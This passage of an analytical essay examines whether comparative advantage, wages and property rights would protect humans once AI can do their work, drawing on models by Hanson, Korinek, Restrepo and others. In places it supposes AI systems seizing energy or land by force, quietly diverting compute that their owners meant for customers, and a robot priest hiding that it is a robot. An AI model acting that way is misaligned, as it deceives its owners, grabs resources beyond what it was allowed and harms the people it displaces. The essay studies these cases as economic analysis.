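The essay concludes that if the person could make a hundred videos a day and the world lasted only one day, the AI would try to seize the energy even with one chance in 50,000 of succeeding. This figure omits the value of the trade the AI would lose if the attempt failed. Trading for a hundred videos saves the AI 1,000 joules, and the energy at stake is a million joules, so the attempt would be worthwhile only with better than one chance in 1,000. The AI would need still better odds if it also risked losing its hardware. Even with this correction, trade gives little protection to someone this inefficient, and the essay says that trade is safe only if other guarantees already protect the weaker party.

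Countries with strong armies often trade with weaker neighbours. One reason, according to the same essay, is that most of a modern country's value lies in its people and infrastructure, which a conqueror would need a long time to rebuild and bring under control. Countries also rarely have an advantage in everything, they suffer damage in wars, and they have to persuade their own citizens to fight. Some of these reasons would apply to an AI that still depended on human engineers for its chips, but they would apply less as the AI learned to run the supply chain itself.

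Both sides argue about the European settlement of North America. Yudkowsky says comparative advantage did not keep Europeans from taking Native Americans' land, because Native Americans' labour wasn't necessarily worth more than the land they lived on. Lermen wrote that Europeans did not trade much with them at all. A reader corrected him, citing the fur and deerskin trades, large purchases of land, and the period when Massachusetts accepted wampum, Native American shell beads, as legal currency. Lermen replied that the trade was still minor compared with the theft. Whatever the proportions, trade and theft continued side by side for a long time, and profitable trade did not stop settlers from taking land.

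### Why people don't trade with ants

People who doubt that a superintelligence would trade with humans often say that "we don't trade with ants". Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, thinks this reply mistakes the reason we don't. Ants could do plenty of useful work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, finding underground leaks or chasing other insects off crops. People couldn't get most of this work by force, since robbing a colony yields only dirt and crumbs.

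Grace estimates what it would cost to hire ants as cleaners. A million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 if they accepted sugar, and she raises this to $5 to tempt them away from foraging. From the time a colony of meat ants takes to strip a small carcass, she estimates that they could carry about 70 grams a day. That is more than the crumbs she would expect on the floor of a small cafeteria, so the ants could clean it for $5 a day, while a human cleaner costs about $35 an hour. These are guesses, but the ants would still be cheaper even if the guesses were wrong by a large margin.

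The deal fails because nobody can explain it to the ants. Ants can't understand what people want or that they would get something in return, and they may not be able to remember an agreement for five minutes. People and AI systems can already talk to each other, so they would not face this obstacle. Grace adds that trade would not require many shared ideas. If people could tell ants that they would get a plate of honey for leaving the house, both sides would benefit.

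Barnett makes a similar argument about mosquitoes. People could give them stored animal blood in return for never biting anyone, which he thinks would cost less than exterminating them, even if nobody cared about mosquitoes. Better technology might make extermination cheaper, but it might make stored blood cheaper too. A reply under Lermen's essay points out that exterminating a species is a one-time expense with more or less permanent benefits. Feeding mosquitoes would cost something every year. People also occupy land and use energy that an AI could put to other uses, so the AI would gain more from removing people than people would from removing mosquitoes.

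Lermen doubts that language would help ants much, since they could never understand an order to look for new submarines. He also notes that people can't build machines to replace ants, while a superintelligence could probably build robots to replace people. Grace concedes much of this second point. Ants can do many things that people can't, but AI may eventually do everything people do, and people would then be less useful to AI than talking ants would be to us. But she sees no reason why this has to happen as soon as AI becomes very powerful, and thinks people might keep various niche uses for a while afterwards.

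Being able to talk does favour humans, because it makes a bargain possible, but it doesn't give them anything to sell. In the mosquito and plate-of-honey bargains, the insects do no work and get something in return for no longer being a nuisance. People could perhaps strike the same kind of deal by selling land to an AI or agreeing not to obstruct it, but the price would depend on how much trouble they could cause and whether anyone enforced their property rights.

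Arranging a trade also takes time. Newman expects that an AI could finish many jobs before a customer had explained them to a human worker, let alone found one and agreed a price. In the hot-dog example, an hour spent arranging the exchange would cancel Freedonia's gain, and six minutes would cancel it if Freedonia were ten times as fast. The delay might matter little to an AI, because it could do other work while it waited, but arranging the trade would still use some compute.

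Newman adds that most jobs use up something besides the worker's time, which the hot-dog arithmetic leaves out. A patient may not want a human surgeon at any price if an AI surgeon has a higher success rate, and a delivery company may not trust a human with a van if an AI crashes less often. A commenter on Newman's essay defends Smith by saying that AI surgeons would be too expensive, because their owners would charge whatever the compute could earn in fusion research or curing disease. This defence works only if compute is that scarce and the compute saved by using a human is worth more than the harm from the human's mistakes.

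### Building a better partner

Ricardo said that his result depended on capital and labour staying in their own countries. England's capitalists, and consumers in both countries, would benefit if the English cloth-makers and their capital moved to Portugal to make the cloth there. They stayed in England because investors distrusted foreign governments and people disliked leaving home. Within one country, he wrote, capital would move quickly from London to Yorkshire if it earned more there. An investor choosing between hiring staff and renting compute is much closer to the case of capital moving within one country, since nothing ties the money to human workers.

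Suppose the food and land that support 50 hours of work in Sylvania could support 50 hours of Freedonian work instead. Sylvanians can make 50 hot dogs in that time and Freedonians can make 83. Anyone who controlled the land and cared only about output would replace the Sylvanians, even though trading with them was better than ignoring them. Lermen objects that Krier's tool divides the work between ten people and ten AI systems, when in practice someone could keep adding AI systems.

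In *Conversation with Noah Smith* (March 2024), Newman objected to Smith that a ruler who wanted only material wealth would surely stop supporting people and spend everything on chip factories, solar panels and mining robots. Compute might be scarce at any given moment, but over time the land, materials and electricity that support people could be used to produce more of it. Smith replied that comparative advantage needs a constraint that prevents this, and that whether one exists "depends on technological considerations".

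Smith suggested that compute may be limited by the cost of a chip factory, which doubles about every four years according to Rock's Law. Energy prices have risen much more slowly, so the limit on compute must be something other than energy, and something people would not compete with AI for. Newman pointed out that companies can still build more factories, or more of the previous generation, even as new ones get more expensive, and Smith agreed.

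When readers of his essay predicted that compute would become extremely cheap, Smith answered that comparative advantage would matter however abundant compute became. He argued that more AI would create more wealth, which would raise demand for AI and the opportunity cost of using it on minor jobs. That holds while compute is scarce. But if companies can keep adding compute, they will do so until another unit earns roughly what it costs to build and run, and its opportunity cost will settle near that figure. In Smith's example, if another gigaflop cost $50 for the hour and did five times as much medical work as a human doctor, nobody would have reason to pay the doctor more than about $10, even if the doctor still had a comparative advantage in medicine.

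Some economists question whether AI would be such a close replacement. Albrecht (2026), in *You are not a horse*, grants that if AI were a perfect substitute for human labour, any cost advantage would lead to it doing all the work, but he thinks the argument depends far too heavily on that assumption. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* gives the example of radiology, where algorithms have surpassed people at reading chest X-rays but radiologists still talk to patients and judge whether a finding needs treatment. This describes many present jobs well, but it doesn't answer Newman, who is asking about a time when AI does those remaining tasks better too.

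Newman and Smith came to agree on most of this. If some natural limit prevents people from turning ever more resources into AI, comparative advantage should leave plenty of work for humans. Governments could create the same effect by capping data centres' energy use, or they could share out the income from natural resources so that people didn't need jobs. Without any of these, many people could become destitute, though Smith added that this would happen only if AI replaced all kinds of human skill. When he reposted his essay in 2026, Smith described it as an argument for some limit on data centres' use of land and energy.

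Newman doesn't expect a natural limit to last. The present shortages of hardware and grid connections provide the limit Smith's argument requires, but only until suppliers catch up.

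## Wages when AI labour can be copied

Comparative advantage does not determine the price of a trade. In the hot-dog example, bargaining decided which of the two countries gained more. Similarly, a worker has a lowest acceptable wage, and an employer will pay no more than it would cost to get the work done another way. If anyone can run another copy of an AI that can do the work, the most an employer will pay depends on the price of compute.

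### A ceiling on pay

Suppose an AI needs k units of compute to do what a worker does in an hour, and each unit costs r. An employer who can buy the work from a machine for k × r has no reason to pay a person more, so in a competitive market the hourly wage w has a ceiling:

w ≤ k × r

An AI that needs five units of compute at $4 each to do a job caps the wage for that job at $20. Hendrickson's rule for choosing between a worker and a machine, when rearranged, gives the same cap. The wage can be lower, for example if many people want the job. It can be higher only if customers value having a person do the work or something such as a law keeps the machine out.

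The wage ceiling falls when compute becomes cheaper or when better software needs less of it. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, measured both effects together for the research group Epoch AI. They found the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five standard tests, or benchmarks, covering mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents. Across the benchmarks, the cost of a given score fell about 13-fold a year.

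If the cost of replacing an hour of someone's work started at $10 and fell at that rate, it would be about 77 cents after one year and 6 cents after two. The fall would probably be less steady for a single job. Roodman and Bye found that costs fall 75-fold a year when AI first reaches a score, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Estimates also vary widely between tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work that found costs fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on another. After two years, a $10 ceiling on the hourly wage would drop to less than two cents at the faster rate and about 96 cents at the slower one.

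Benchmark costs are only a proxy for the cost of work, as Roodman and Bye acknowledge. A test question contains everything needed to answer it, and somebody already knows the answer. At work, an AI may have to find out what the customer wants and try several times, and a person may have to check the result. Suppose an AI drafts a contract for $10 and a lawyer who charges $200 an hour spends 15 minutes checking it. The total is $60, and it would still be just over $50 if the AI's cost fell to 6 cents. Nils Lehr, commenting under the article, adds that prices may be falling partly because investors cover the AI companies' losses.

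The ceiling also applies only to work that AI can already do. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test in which six models tried tasks from Epoch's own work and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. No amount of compute can yet replace the employee on such tasks, so k is effectively infinite.

### Plentiful compute and scarce energy

When manufacturers can add as much compute as they like, its price settles near the cost of building and running another unit. For the $30,000 accelerator described earlier, depreciation and electricity cost about 63 cents an hour. Cooling, networking and the building cost extra. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, servers make up 60% of the cost of owning a one-gigawatt AI data centre, so the full cost is probably closer to $1 an hour. If an AI needed one accelerator for an hour to do an hour of someone's work, the wage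 ceiling would be about $1 an hour, rising to about $20 if it needed twenty accelerators.

If energy were scarce, however, more demand for AI would raise the price of compute instead of the amount, and the wage ceiling would rise with it, as Smith and Hendrickson expect when compute is scarce. But people need energy and land too, so a higher wage in dollars might not buy them more. Suppose energy were the only cost of compute, and an AI used one kilowatt-hour to do an hour of someone's work. An employer would pay the worker at most the price of one kilowatt-hour for that hour, so an hour's wage could not buy more than one kilowatt-hour, however high the price rose.

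The worker also needs food. Solar panels covering one person's share of the world's cropland could produce about 480 kilowatt-hours a day. A landowner who could sell that electricity would want a similar sum for growing food instead, which the worker in this example could not pay. Scarce energy therefore keeps the worker employed, but their standard of living may still fall.

### Four models of wages

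Economists have built similar reasoning into models of the whole economy and reached quite different results for wages. The table compares Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), Caselli and Manning's *Robot Arithmetic* (2017), Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) and Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025). AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do all the work people can do.

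| Model | Can machines replace every worker? | Does anything else limit output? | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Yes, once computers are cheap enough | Yes, through diminishing returns | They rise with output, then fall with the price of computers |
| Caselli and Manning | No | No | The average rises unless investment goods become dearer relative to consumer goods |
| Korinek and Suh | Only if human tasks have a maximum complexity | Only in one extension | They collapse if machines can do every task, but may otherwise rise for ever |
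| Restrepo | Yes, with enough compute | No | They settle at the value of the compute that would replace the worker |

Hanson starts from a standard formula for output:

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

Here A is the level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital. Labour is the sum of human workers, H, and machines intelligent enough to replace them, U. While such machines cost too much to be worth building, U is zero and the wage is αY/H, so it rises with output per person, Y/H. Ordinary computers raise wages by making workers more productive. Once intelligent machines are worth building, investors build them until the machines earn just enough to repay their cost. People doing the same work as the machines earn the same amount, so wages then fall as fast as computer prices.

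In Hanson's example, computer prices halve every two years, and the economy grows 4.3% a year before intelligent machines arrive and 45% a year afterwards. Wages then halve every two years, even though total output doubles every 18 months. In a more gradual version, machines take over one type of job at a time, starting with those in which people have the smallest advantage. The wage equals a computer's earnings multiplied by the human advantage in the job that machines are about to take. This is the same ceiling as before, with the human advantage as k. If there were always another job in which people had a much larger advantage, wages could go on rising.

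Caselli and Manning reach a more hopeful result by assuming constant returns to scale, competitive markets and a constant interest rate. Constant returns mean that doubling all inputs doubles output. With one type of good and one type of worker, the argument is short. Total wages are whatever remains of output after firms have paid for materials and capital:

wL = F − X − (r + δ)K

F is gross output, X is materials, r here is the interest rate and δ is the rate at which capital wears out. Suppose output is 100, of which 40 pays for materials and capital and 60 goes to workers. A new technology raises output to 110 from the same inputs. Competition and the fixed interest rate keep the payment for materials and capital at 40, so workers get 70. Firms might then buy more capital, but they would pay for it out of the extra output it produces.

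Caselli and Manning prove that, with many goods and many types of worker, the average real wage rises if the price of investment goods, such as machines, does not rise relative to that of consumer goods. Most data suggest that investment goods have been getting relatively cheaper. They also prove that at least one type of worker always gains, and that all types gain if people can move freely between occupations. If people can't move, some workers may lose a great deal.

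The gains go to workers in this model because labour is the only input whose supply can't expand. Caselli and Manning accept that the benefits might instead go to the owners of another fixed factor, such as a rare earth needed to make robots, and that labour would stop being a fixed factor if robots could do everything people do. In their model, wages and all prices would then fall to zero, an outcome they call total abundance. They compare economies that have already settled down, so they can't show how people would fare during the transition. Their results are a good answer to the view that any new machine must hurt workers, but they don't cover an AI that anyone can copy.

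Korinek and Suh ask how close to full automation an economy has to be before wages fall. They divide work into very small tasks, each with a level of complexity, and let machines do every task below a limit that rises over time. The tasks complement one another, so output suffers if any of them falls behind. As long as machines are plentiful relative to the tasks they can do, people are scarce in the remaining tasks and earn more than machines. But automation spreads the machines over more tasks and crowds people into fewer. Labour loses its scarcity when the automated share of tasks reaches

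K / (K + L)

With equal amounts of capital and labour, this happens when machines can do half of all tasks. With ten times as much capital as labour, it happens when they can do ten elevenths, or about 91%. In Korinek and Suh's example of the second case, wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks and then fall by about 85%. So rising wages during automation would be weak evidence that they will keep rising.

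Long-run wages depend on whether human tasks have a maximum complexity. If they do, perhaps because the brain's computing capacity is finite, machines eventually do all of them and wages collapse to what a machine earns. In a simulation where full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. If more complex tasks always remain, wages depend on how quickly machines take them over. With the values used in the simulations, wages grow 2% a year if automation removes 1% of the remaining human tasks each year. They grow fastest when automation removes 9% a year, and collapse if it removes more than 18%, because investment in new machines can't keep up.

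A fixed factor makes the outlook for wages worse. When Korinek and Suh assume that one earns a tenth of all income, wages peak after about ten years and labour stops being scarce after 25, even though some tasks always remain for people. But AI might also speed up research, which would raise the earnings of both people and machines. Korinek and Suh expect fixed factors to slow these gains eventually, but they don't model both effects together.

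Restrepo assumes that enough compute can do any job and that the supply of compute grows without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy, which has to grow for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as hospitality, which doesn't. Machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, and some supplementary work may be left to people alone. Where people and machines do the same work, the wage is

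W = A × CEU

A is now the value of a unit of compute, and CEU is the number of units needed to replace the worker. If replacing someone takes three units in one job and eight in another, the worker does better in the second job and earns the value of eight units. People in supplementary jobs that haven't been automated earn less than the value of the compute needed to replace them, because otherwise employers would automate the jobs.

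Labour's share of income falls towards zero in Restrepo's model because compute keeps growing while the amount needed to replace all human workers stays fixed. He cites estimates that a brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that the world's computers perform about 10²¹. That total is out of date, since Epoch AI reports that Broadcom shipped Google AI chips equal to two million H100s, or about 2 × 10²¹ operations a second, in the third quarter of 2026 alone. But even a hundred times Restrepo's total would match at most ten million brains, in a world of 8.2 billion people. Labour's share would therefore take a long time to vanish if AI needed as much compute as a brain, but it would fall sooner, and the wage ceiling would be lower, if AI needed far less.

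Restrepo also proves that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AGI, in an economy with no compute at all. They could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. If they earned less outside the zone, moving some of them into it would raise total output, which is impossible if a competitive economy already uses everyone where they add most. In Korinek and Suh's example, the wage after the 85% fall is exactly what it was when machines did nothing. Restrepo's theorem is therefore consistent with workers losing everything that machines had added to their pay.

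People in the zone would also need land and energy, and would have to compete with the AI economy for them. Restrepo acknowledges that his argument about wages fails in that case. He replies that AI would help expand the supply of such inputs, and that the total of wages and land income would still rise. A higher total helps workers only if they own some of the land.

Hanson and Restrepo disagree about wages mainly because they make different assumptions about other scarce inputs. Restrepo's model has none, so a unit of compute keeps its value however many units there are. Hanson assumes that doubling every input less than doubles output. Each additional machine then adds less output, and investors keep building machines until the earnings from another one only just cover its cost. As Caselli and Manning point out, diminishing returns often stand for a fixed factor that the model leaves out.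 Land and minerals are such factors, so Hanson's version seems the safer guide to an economy that has grown very large, though new technology could delay when they start to matter.

### What an AI would earn

Competition from copies would limit what an AI could earn by selling its own labour, just as it would limit a person's wage. Suppose customers pay $20 an hour for some programming, and an AI can do it on one chip at a full cost of $1 an hour. The first AI to do so makes a profit of $19 an hour. If other people can run copies of it, or of a rival that is just as good, they can offer the work for $15, then $5, until the price is close to $1. Each copy can then pay for its chip and electricity, but has almost nothing left to save.

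The machines in Hanson's analysis include "uploads", computer simulations of particular human brains. A simulated engineer might be as talented as the original, but its pay would still fall if anyone could run thousands of copies. Hanson calls the result Malthusian, after the economist who argued that population grows until most people earn only enough to live on. The number of machine intelligences grows faster than output, so each has less and less to consume. Their wages also have to repay whoever funded their creation, whether an owner or a lender.

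Current prices suggest that a skill advantage doesn't last long. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a newly reached score falls 66% in a quarter, perhaps because AI companies can charge extra only until competitors catch up. At that rate, work that sold for $20 an hour would sell for $6.80 after three months and 27 cents after a year. The AI's running cost would fall too, but the AI would have to keep improving to stay ahead. An AI that alone controlled the files needed to run it could stop others from copying it, but not from building a rival.

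An AI could earn more if it owned its chips while they were scarce. Korinek and Suh model a burst of automation in which each kind of capital suits only certain tasks. At first there is too little compute for all the newly automated tasks, so it earns as much as the people who still do them. Wages fall as companies install more compute, until machines have taken over all of these tasks. Wages then rise again, and the return on compute drops until it matches the return on other investments. Chip owners' high earnings are therefore temporary, though Korinek and Suh think the adjustment may take a long time. After that, only assets in fixed supply, such as land, would keep earning a rent.

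An AI could partly make up for low pay by running many copies of itself. If each of a million copies made one cent an hour, together they would earn nearly $88 million a year. Perfect competition would eliminate even that income, but few real markets are perfectly competitive. An AI that started selling its labour before rivals caught up could also earn its first money to invest. An AI that wanted much more than its running costs would still have good reason to turn its wages into property as soon as it could.

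### The horse precedent

Horses are the usual example of workers whom machines replaced. Hanson notes that technology such as carriages first made horses more useful, and that cars later replaced them. The United States had almost 26 million horses and mules in 1920, close to the highest number ever. That number had fallen by 44% by 1940 and by 87% by 1958, to less than 3.4 million.

According to *Reshaping the Landscape*, work animals on farms ate the output of about 22% of the cropland that Americans harvested between 1880 and 1920, and those in cities and mines ate another 5%. The land used to feed them peaked at about 93 million acres in 1915, or between three and four acres per animal, and fell to about 5 million acres by 1960. Horses could still pull ploughs as well as before, but the value of their work had fallen below the cost of their feed, and farmers could use the land for something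 else.

*what about the horses* gives three reasons why people may fare better than horses did. Engines could replace horses completely, while AI is an imperfect substitute for people. Unlike horses, people can use new technology and capital to become more productive. People also own the AI systems and will spend some of the profits on things that other people make.

Imperfect substitution can make a large difference to pay. *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* describes an economy that could grow without any workers but in which people still add something that machines don't. A simple formula with these properties is

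Y = K + √(K × L)

With one unit of labour and four of capital, output is 6 and the wage is 1. With 10,000 units of capital, output is 10,100 and the wage is 50. Labour's share of output falls from 17% to about 0.5%, even though the worker earns fifty times as much. The wage has no ceiling in this example because no fixed amount of capital can do everything the worker does. If an AI could, the wage would stop rising when it reached the cost of the AI.

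The argument about technology has a similar weakness. Better tools make a person more productive, but an AI could use the same tools, and the employer would still compare the person with the AI. Ownership is a more important difference. Unlike horses, many people own shares or land, though this helps them only as long as they keep it.

### Paying for human service

Some customers may want a person even when a machine does the job just as well. Decades after a computer first beat the world chess champion in a match, people still pay to watch human players because they want to see people play. But only a small number of players make a living from chess.

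Hanson shows that a fairly small demand for work that only people can do could keep wages rising. In his example, labour gets at least 25% of output at the start. If such work later accounts for 5% of output, wages rise with output again, and the economy doubles every 27 months instead of every 18. Wages would at first fall to a fifth of their earlier share of output, but with growth that fast, they would return to their old level in five to six years.

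Korinek and Suh call jobs that society keeps for people "nostalgic", and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. With enough of these jobs, wages could keep growing even when machines can do everything. A government could have the same effect by limiting automation. In their simulation, limiting automation prevents wages from collapsing with little loss of output at first, but the economy eventually loses almost all the output it could have had.

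Restrepo doubts that the human touch is irreplaceable. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if an AI matched the best in the world, knew the patient perfectly and was available at any hour, and whether parents would keep a sick child from a better AI doctor. In his model, an AI can make up for a preference for people by using more compute, so the preference raises the ceiling on human wages but doesn't remove it. This argument is more convincing for medicine, where patients want to get well, than for chess, where people care that the players are human.

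Customers also have to know that they are getting a person. Epoch AI found that American adults could identify AI images from early versions of the image generator Midjourney about 71% of the time, but those from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time, which is close to guessing. Someone who wants a picture by a human artist therefore has to trust the seller or watch the artist at work. Waiters and nurses can prove more easily that they are human, at least until robots become convincing. Korinek and Suh mention a robot priest that might make deliberate mistakes to hide that it was a robot.

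Chess audiences show that a preference for human work exists, and the image test shows that buyers struggle to act on it when they see only the product. Neither shows how much extra people would pay for human service if the machine version cost almost nothing. Hanson's result also depends on what the owners of capital want, and an AI that owned capital might have no use for human waiters or musicians.

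## Humans and machines as rival users of the same resources

An AI that owned capital might never pay for human services such as a waiter's, but it would still spend its income, and people need many of the things it would buy, such as land and electricity. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, modelled an economy in which people and machines share a limited supply of these resources. The model treats the two groups alike, as Korinek's relabelled US accounts did, and each group grows or shrinks according to how much of the supply it absorbs.

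### How the model works

Suppose a group has N members in one period. In the next period it has

N′ = G(x) × N

Here x is the amount each member absorbs, and G is a growth factor that rises with x. Upkeep, written s, is the amount at which G equals 1 and the group maintains its size. A group grows if it gets more than s per member and shrinks if it gets less. Korinek counts members by how much work they can do, so a group can grow through better education or faster chips as well as through greater numbers.

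The equation applies equally whether a program copies itself on purpose or people keep copying it because it is useful. Korinek notes that an entity doesn't need consciousness to absorb resources.

Output depends on the work of both groups and on a fixed factor T, such as land or energy:

Y = T^α × (aH + bM)^(1−α)

H is the number of people and M the number of machines, while a and b measure how productive each person and each machine is. The sum in brackets is effective labour. A machine with b = 4 can replace four people with a = 1 in any job. In a competitive market, the owners of T receive the share α of output as rent, and the rest goes to whoever does the work. Because T is fixed, output less than doubles when the workforce doubles.

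The human and machine populations are stable when their combined upkeep equals output. Many combinations of population sizes satisfy this condition. Korinek's "dynamic Malthusian frontier" is the set of those combinations in which neither population could be larger without the other being smaller.

### A worked case

Let α be 0.5, let T, a and both upkeeps be 1, and let b be 4. Output is then √(H + 4M), and the populations are stable when

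H + M = √(H + 4M)

Without machines, this gives H = 1, which could stand for a billion people or any other number. Output is also 1, with half going to workers as wages and half to landowners as rent. If everyone owns an equal share of the land, each person gets half of their upkeep from work and half from rent.

Adding a machine lets the economy support more people as long as the machine produces more than it uses. Its marginal product is 4 × 0.5 / √(H + 4M), or 2/Y, and its upkeep is 1, so each added machine increases the number of people the economy can support until output reaches 2. At that point H + M = 2 and H + 4M = 4, which gives 4/3 people and 2/3 machines. This is the human maximum, the largest number of people the economy can support. The machine maximum has four machines and no people, because the machines use all four units they produce.

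| | People | Machines | Output | Human wage | People's share of the rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machines | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | All |
| Human maximum | 4/3 | 2/3 | 2 | 1/4 | All |
| Between the two maxima | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1/6 | 5/9 |
| Machine maximum | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1/8 | None |

When the human population peaks, it is a third larger than before, even though the wage has halved to a quarter of subsistence. Land rent provides the other three quarters. The last row shows the wage a person would earn if one were there to work.

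Machines at the human maximum earn exactly their upkeep. Korinek suggests that people may own everything, including the machines, or that the machines may be "emancipated but broke". A free machine that sells its work and owns no land therefore ends up with no more than an owned machine. This agrees with the earlier argument that competition from copies would hold an AI's pay close to its running costs. Machines in this model need some of the rent to get more than upkeep.

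Machines might receive income without legally owning anything. Korinek suggests that sufficiently intelligent machines could earn agency rents, the extra income an agent keeps because its employer can't check everything it does. A human manager might buy an unnecessary company jet, and an AI might assign itself computing time that its owner thought was going to customers. In 2018, Korinek saw an early form of this in large technology companies, which were accumulating savings while their shareholders had little control. Those companies have since spent most of their spare cash on data centres, but this is more simply explained by shareholders hoping for a profit than by machines keeping part of the proceeds.

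In the row between the two maxima, people own five ninths of the land and are as numerous as before machines arrived. Their population would be higher with a larger share and lower with a smaller one. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) compare AI systems that keep their own income to foreign investors. It makes no difference to the domestic population whether the gains go to foreigners or to an autonomous AI.

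### How good machines must be to help people

In the worked case, machines help people only if b is greater than 2. Starting from one person and no machines, the first machine adds b × 0.5 units of output and uses 1 unit. A machine as productive as a person (b = 1) would therefore add 0.5 units and use 1. People with the same marginal product can survive because they also receive rent, but any rent that went to machines would reduce people's share.

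The same steps give Korinek's general condition. Machines raise the number of people the economy can support if

(1−α) × b / s_M > a / s_H

where s_M is a machine's upkeep and s_H is a person's. With the values above, this is 0.5 × b > 1. Cheaper upkeep helps as much as higher productivity does, so a machine with b = 1.5 would also pass the test if its upkeep fell to 0.7.

But landowners might use machines well before the machines pass this test. So far, every person in the model has had a share of the rent. If workers own no land, their numbers instead grow until their marginal product falls to subsistence, which is how *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes the centuries before the Industrial Revolution. If a few landowners who don't work keep all the rent, the working population settles at a quarter, output is a half, and total wages and total rent are a quarter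 each.

Suppose these landowners can buy machines with b = 1.5. They add machines until the last one produces only its upkeep, which happens when output reaches 0.75. A worker then produces two thirds of subsistence, so the working population falls to zero. Rent rises from 0.25 to 0.375, but the combined income of workers and landowners falls from 0.5 to 0.375. Samuelson (1988) proved a similar result in *Mathematical Vindication of Ricardo on Machinery*, using an example about robots. If the number of workers adjusts to keep wages at subsistence, a profitable machine can reduce total wages by more than it raises rent and interest.

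In this example, landowners gain from any machine with b above 1, but total human income rises only if b is above 2. If b is between 1 and 2, landowners still have good reason to buy machines, even though the machines make people as a whole poorer.

### The long-run proposition

Korinek then supposes that machines keep getting better while people stay the same. With the values above, a person's wage at the machine maximum is 1/(2b), so it is an eighth of subsistence when b is 4 and an eightieth when b is 40. In the general model, which allows many goods and other production functions, Korinek's proposition is that both the marginal product of human labour and the number of people fall towards zero, unless one of three conditions holds:

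1. AI systems have no property rights, so the economy stays at the human maximum.
2. AI systems have no use for any of the fixed factors that go into producing what people consume.
3. Human labour is essential for producing at least one good that AI systems cannot do without.

The proposition's title, "Iron Law of Population/Law of Iron Population", is a pun on Malthus's theory of population. The human population could fall without starvation, because birth rates are already below replacement level in many rich countries, and expensive housing and food could lower them further.

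### If AI systems hold no property

AI systems cannot legally own property today, so this condition holds, but people could deliberately change that. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a type of corporation through which AI agents would hold resources, including the compute they run on. This is meant to make the agents easier to control, because an agent that might lose its compute has a reason to obey the law. But a successful agent's resources would also grow, so it would begin to collect some of the rent.

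In the worked case, people can survive without owning everything. If they own a tenth of the land and machines own the rest, the stable economy has 0.22 people when b = 4. If b rises to 40 and people keep their tenth, it has 1.93, almost twice as many as before machines existed. Their wages are almost nothing by then, but better machines have made the land so productive that a tenth of the rent supports them. People would die out only if their share of the land kept shrinking fast enough to cancel this growth in rent.

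The condition therefore depends more on whether people keep a lasting share than on whether AI systems own anything. People might sell their land to machines that offered a good price, which is why Korinek considers reserving some resources for people. Machines might also take the land by force. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, objects to relying on law alone, because what the weaker side can get from a bargain depends on what would happen to it without one. People could accept a peaceful deal that left them worse off than before AI because refusing would be worse still.

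### If they do not want what people need

Korinek's second condition requires that AI systems have no use for *any* of the fixed factors used to produce what humans consume, and it is almost certainly not met. Data centres use land and electricity, and solar farms can compete with crops for the same fields. An AI might prefer deserts, which people hardly use, but it would have reason to bid for farmland once the best desert sites were taken.

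This competition would hurt people more slowly if fixed factors such as land were less important. In the worked case, they earn half of all income, which is a lot for a modern economy. If α were 0.1 instead, the machine maximum would have 4⁹ machines, or about 262,000, instead of four. Output would also have to grow 262,000-fold, which would take 34 years at the 45% annual growth in Hanson's example and more than 400 years at 3%. The final wage would still be far below subsistence, at 0.225 instead of 0.125.

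The danger in Korinek's model comes entirely from inputs that nobody can reproduce. If α were zero, people and machines would not compete, because output would be aH + bM and each person would go on producing one unit however many machines there were. *The economics of transformative AI* describes a future close to this, in which people can accumulate both ordinary capital and intelligent machines without limit.

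Better machines don't always make such inputs more expensive, however. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) analyses an economy with an automated good, an asset in fixed supply, and a third good that serves as money. Rent on the asset rises only if cheap automated goods leave consumers with more money to bid for it. Let v(x) be the benefit a person gets from x units of the automated good, and let

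ρ = −x × v″(x) / v′(x)

ρ measures how quickly an extra unit of a good loses its value as people get more. If ρ is above 1, its value falls so fast that people spend less on the good as it gets cheaper, and rent rises as a result. For example, if the price of food halves and people buy only 20% more, their food bill falls by 40%, and they can offer more for a house by the sea. If ρ is 1, rent stays the same, and if it is below 1, rent falls. According to the paper, a fixed stock of compute earns a lasting rent only while its capacity limits what users can do.

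The bidders in that economy are consumers, and their number doesn't grow. In Korinek's model, cheaper machines also mean more machines, each needing land or energy to run. So the result shows that abundance need not drive up rents, but it is less reassuring when the number of AIs can grow.

### If they still need people

The third condition is currently the strongest protection, because an AI that let people disappear before robots could operate the whole supply chain would soon run out of working chips.

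Mohseni estimates how much protection this gives, using a model in which an AI and humanity divide one unit of resources. The AI is fully productive only if people get a large enough share to maintain their labour, institutions and infrastructure. Without people, it produces a fraction θ of what it otherwise could. AI also makes people more productive, so they may need only a small share to be as well off as they were before. If the AI doesn't care about people, both sides can gain from exchange only if

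θ < 1 − (the larger of the two shares)

Suppose people need 10% of resources to keep working and 20% to be as well off as before. An AI with θ = 0.5 would be willing to give up 20%, since it would otherwise lose half its output. With θ = 0.85, it would give up at most 15%, so people would keep working but be worse off than before AI. With θ above 0.9, it would give them nothing. The AI's overall capability doesn't appear in this condition, so a very capable AI that can't repair its own power plants needs people more than a weaker one that can.

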